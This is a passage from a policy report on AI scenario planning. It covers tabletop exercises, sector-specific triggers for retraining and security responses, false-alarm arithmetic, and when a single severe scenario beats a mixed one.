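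In the cyberattack exercise, players who blamed China wanted to prepare for military action, while those who blamed a rogue AI wanted to work with China to contain it. The government couldn't do both, so players looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Playing the same attack in a uniform economy and a mixed one would show which of these responses make sense in both. Repeating the exercise is practical because players need no preparation.

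RAND researchers have also studied what businesses and civil society groups could do about AI risks. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, which draws partly on five tabletop exercises, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) point out that many of AI's effects will occur in places the state doesn't directly control. This is a good reason to give a hospital or a bank its own player in an exercise.

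### Triggers for each sector

A trigger is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that prompts a planner to review a decision or start a response. Two examples from Sarma and colleagues are AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would call for a review of plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

The second example shows how hard it is to define a trigger. Suppose a developer reports that its agents complete 55% of the research tasks its staff give them. That figure leaves out the work that researchers kept for themselves, so the agents may be doing less than half of all the research. Two officials could reasonably disagree about whether the trigger had fired.

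Sarma and colleagues match triggers to types of policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a risk before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are measurable. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues don't set separate triggers for each sector, but they call for sector-specific models of automation and the barriers to adoption.

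Separate triggers matter because one sector may reach its trigger years before another. In the earlier example table for 2030, software firms had cut 15% of their jobs since 2026 and local government had cut 2%, while hospitals had added 4%. Suppose a retraining fund opens to a sector once its jobs are 10% below the 2026 level. At a steady pace, software firms would reach that point in 2029 and local government in 2046, while hospitals never would. A single economy-wide trigger could miss the software workers entirely, like the support scheme described earlier that began only at 8% national unemployment.

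The sign to watch can differ between sectors too. All but the last of these examples are invented.

| Unit | Sign to watch | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Software firms | Jobs fall 10% below the 2026 level | Open the retraining fund to their workers |
| Hospitals | The law stops requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis | Send inspectors to check AI diagnoses |
| Local government | A supplier's fault delays benefit payments for a week | Require staff to check letters individually |
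| AI developers | AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself | Review security and emergency plans |

The response has to exist before the trigger fires. Sarma and colleagues warn that unemployment insurance funding, retraining places and benefits that move with workers between jobs all take years of legislation and administration. If the software trigger fires in 2029 and the government needs three years to set up courses, the first workers start retraining in 2032. It is better to build a small programme now and use the trigger to decide when and where to expand it.

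Separate triggers also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of 20 sectors has an independent 5% chance per year of setting off its trigger because of a data error or a temporary slump. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Requiring the sign to last for two quarters would reduce false alarms but delay help. Organisations in sectors that receive money when their jobs fall may also find ways to make the figures look worse.

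Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy dramatically. People also disagree about what these milestones mean. Their caution makes sense for security rules, where the right response depends on the details, but it is less convincing for payments to workers. Unemployment insurance already pays people automatically when they lose their jobs, and waiting for a review could leave them without income.

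### When a mixed future isn't worth the cost

Adding a mixed future takes time. For the freight workshops, Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi describe a symposium, 12 draft scenarios, a survey to narrow them to four, and a 12-page brochure and five-minute video for each of the four. Each scenario also needed its own group of 10 to 15 experts for a full day. Stress tests grow too. Testing three options in three futures requires nine payoffs, but scoring four sectors separately raises that to 36, and someone has to defend every number.

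Confusion is a less visible drawback of mixed futures. The European Environment Agency describes a Dutch planning project whose members understood its scenario axes in three contradictory ways. They never agreed on one and published several reports that used the axes differently. People could misread a mixed future even more easily, because "fast" might describe AI's abilities, its use in banks or the average of all sectors. Defining each level beside the table would prevent some of this confusion. Mixed futures also concern several departments at once, and the agency notes that public bodies already struggle to agree on who a scenario exercise is for.

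Preparing for catastrophes is probably the clearest case where one severe, uniform scenario works better than a mixed one. Viral Uplift used a single pandemic for all ten runs, and its 119 participants gave the highest priority to disease surveillance and early warning. Suppose a surveillance network takes 1 point off the outcome in every future and prevents a loss of 100 in a severe pandemic. Not building it has a regret of 99 in the pandemic, while building it has a regret of 1 if no pandemic comes. A mixed future would change the choice only if building the network had a regret above 99 there, but that regret can never exceed 1.

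Planning for the worst can also go too far. Sarma and colleagues warn that the possibility of disaster can justify almost any spending on safety, and that hasty rules may favour large companies over new ones. They add that the harm from such measures is easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. A severe scenario is therefore a good guide when preparing for it requires little sacrifice, but not when it means, for example, banning AI tools that hospitals already use.

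Differences between sectors matter again once the government has decided to prepare. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure. A uniform scenario can show that hospitals need backups, but an official deciding which hospitals get them first has to know which ones could keep working without AI.
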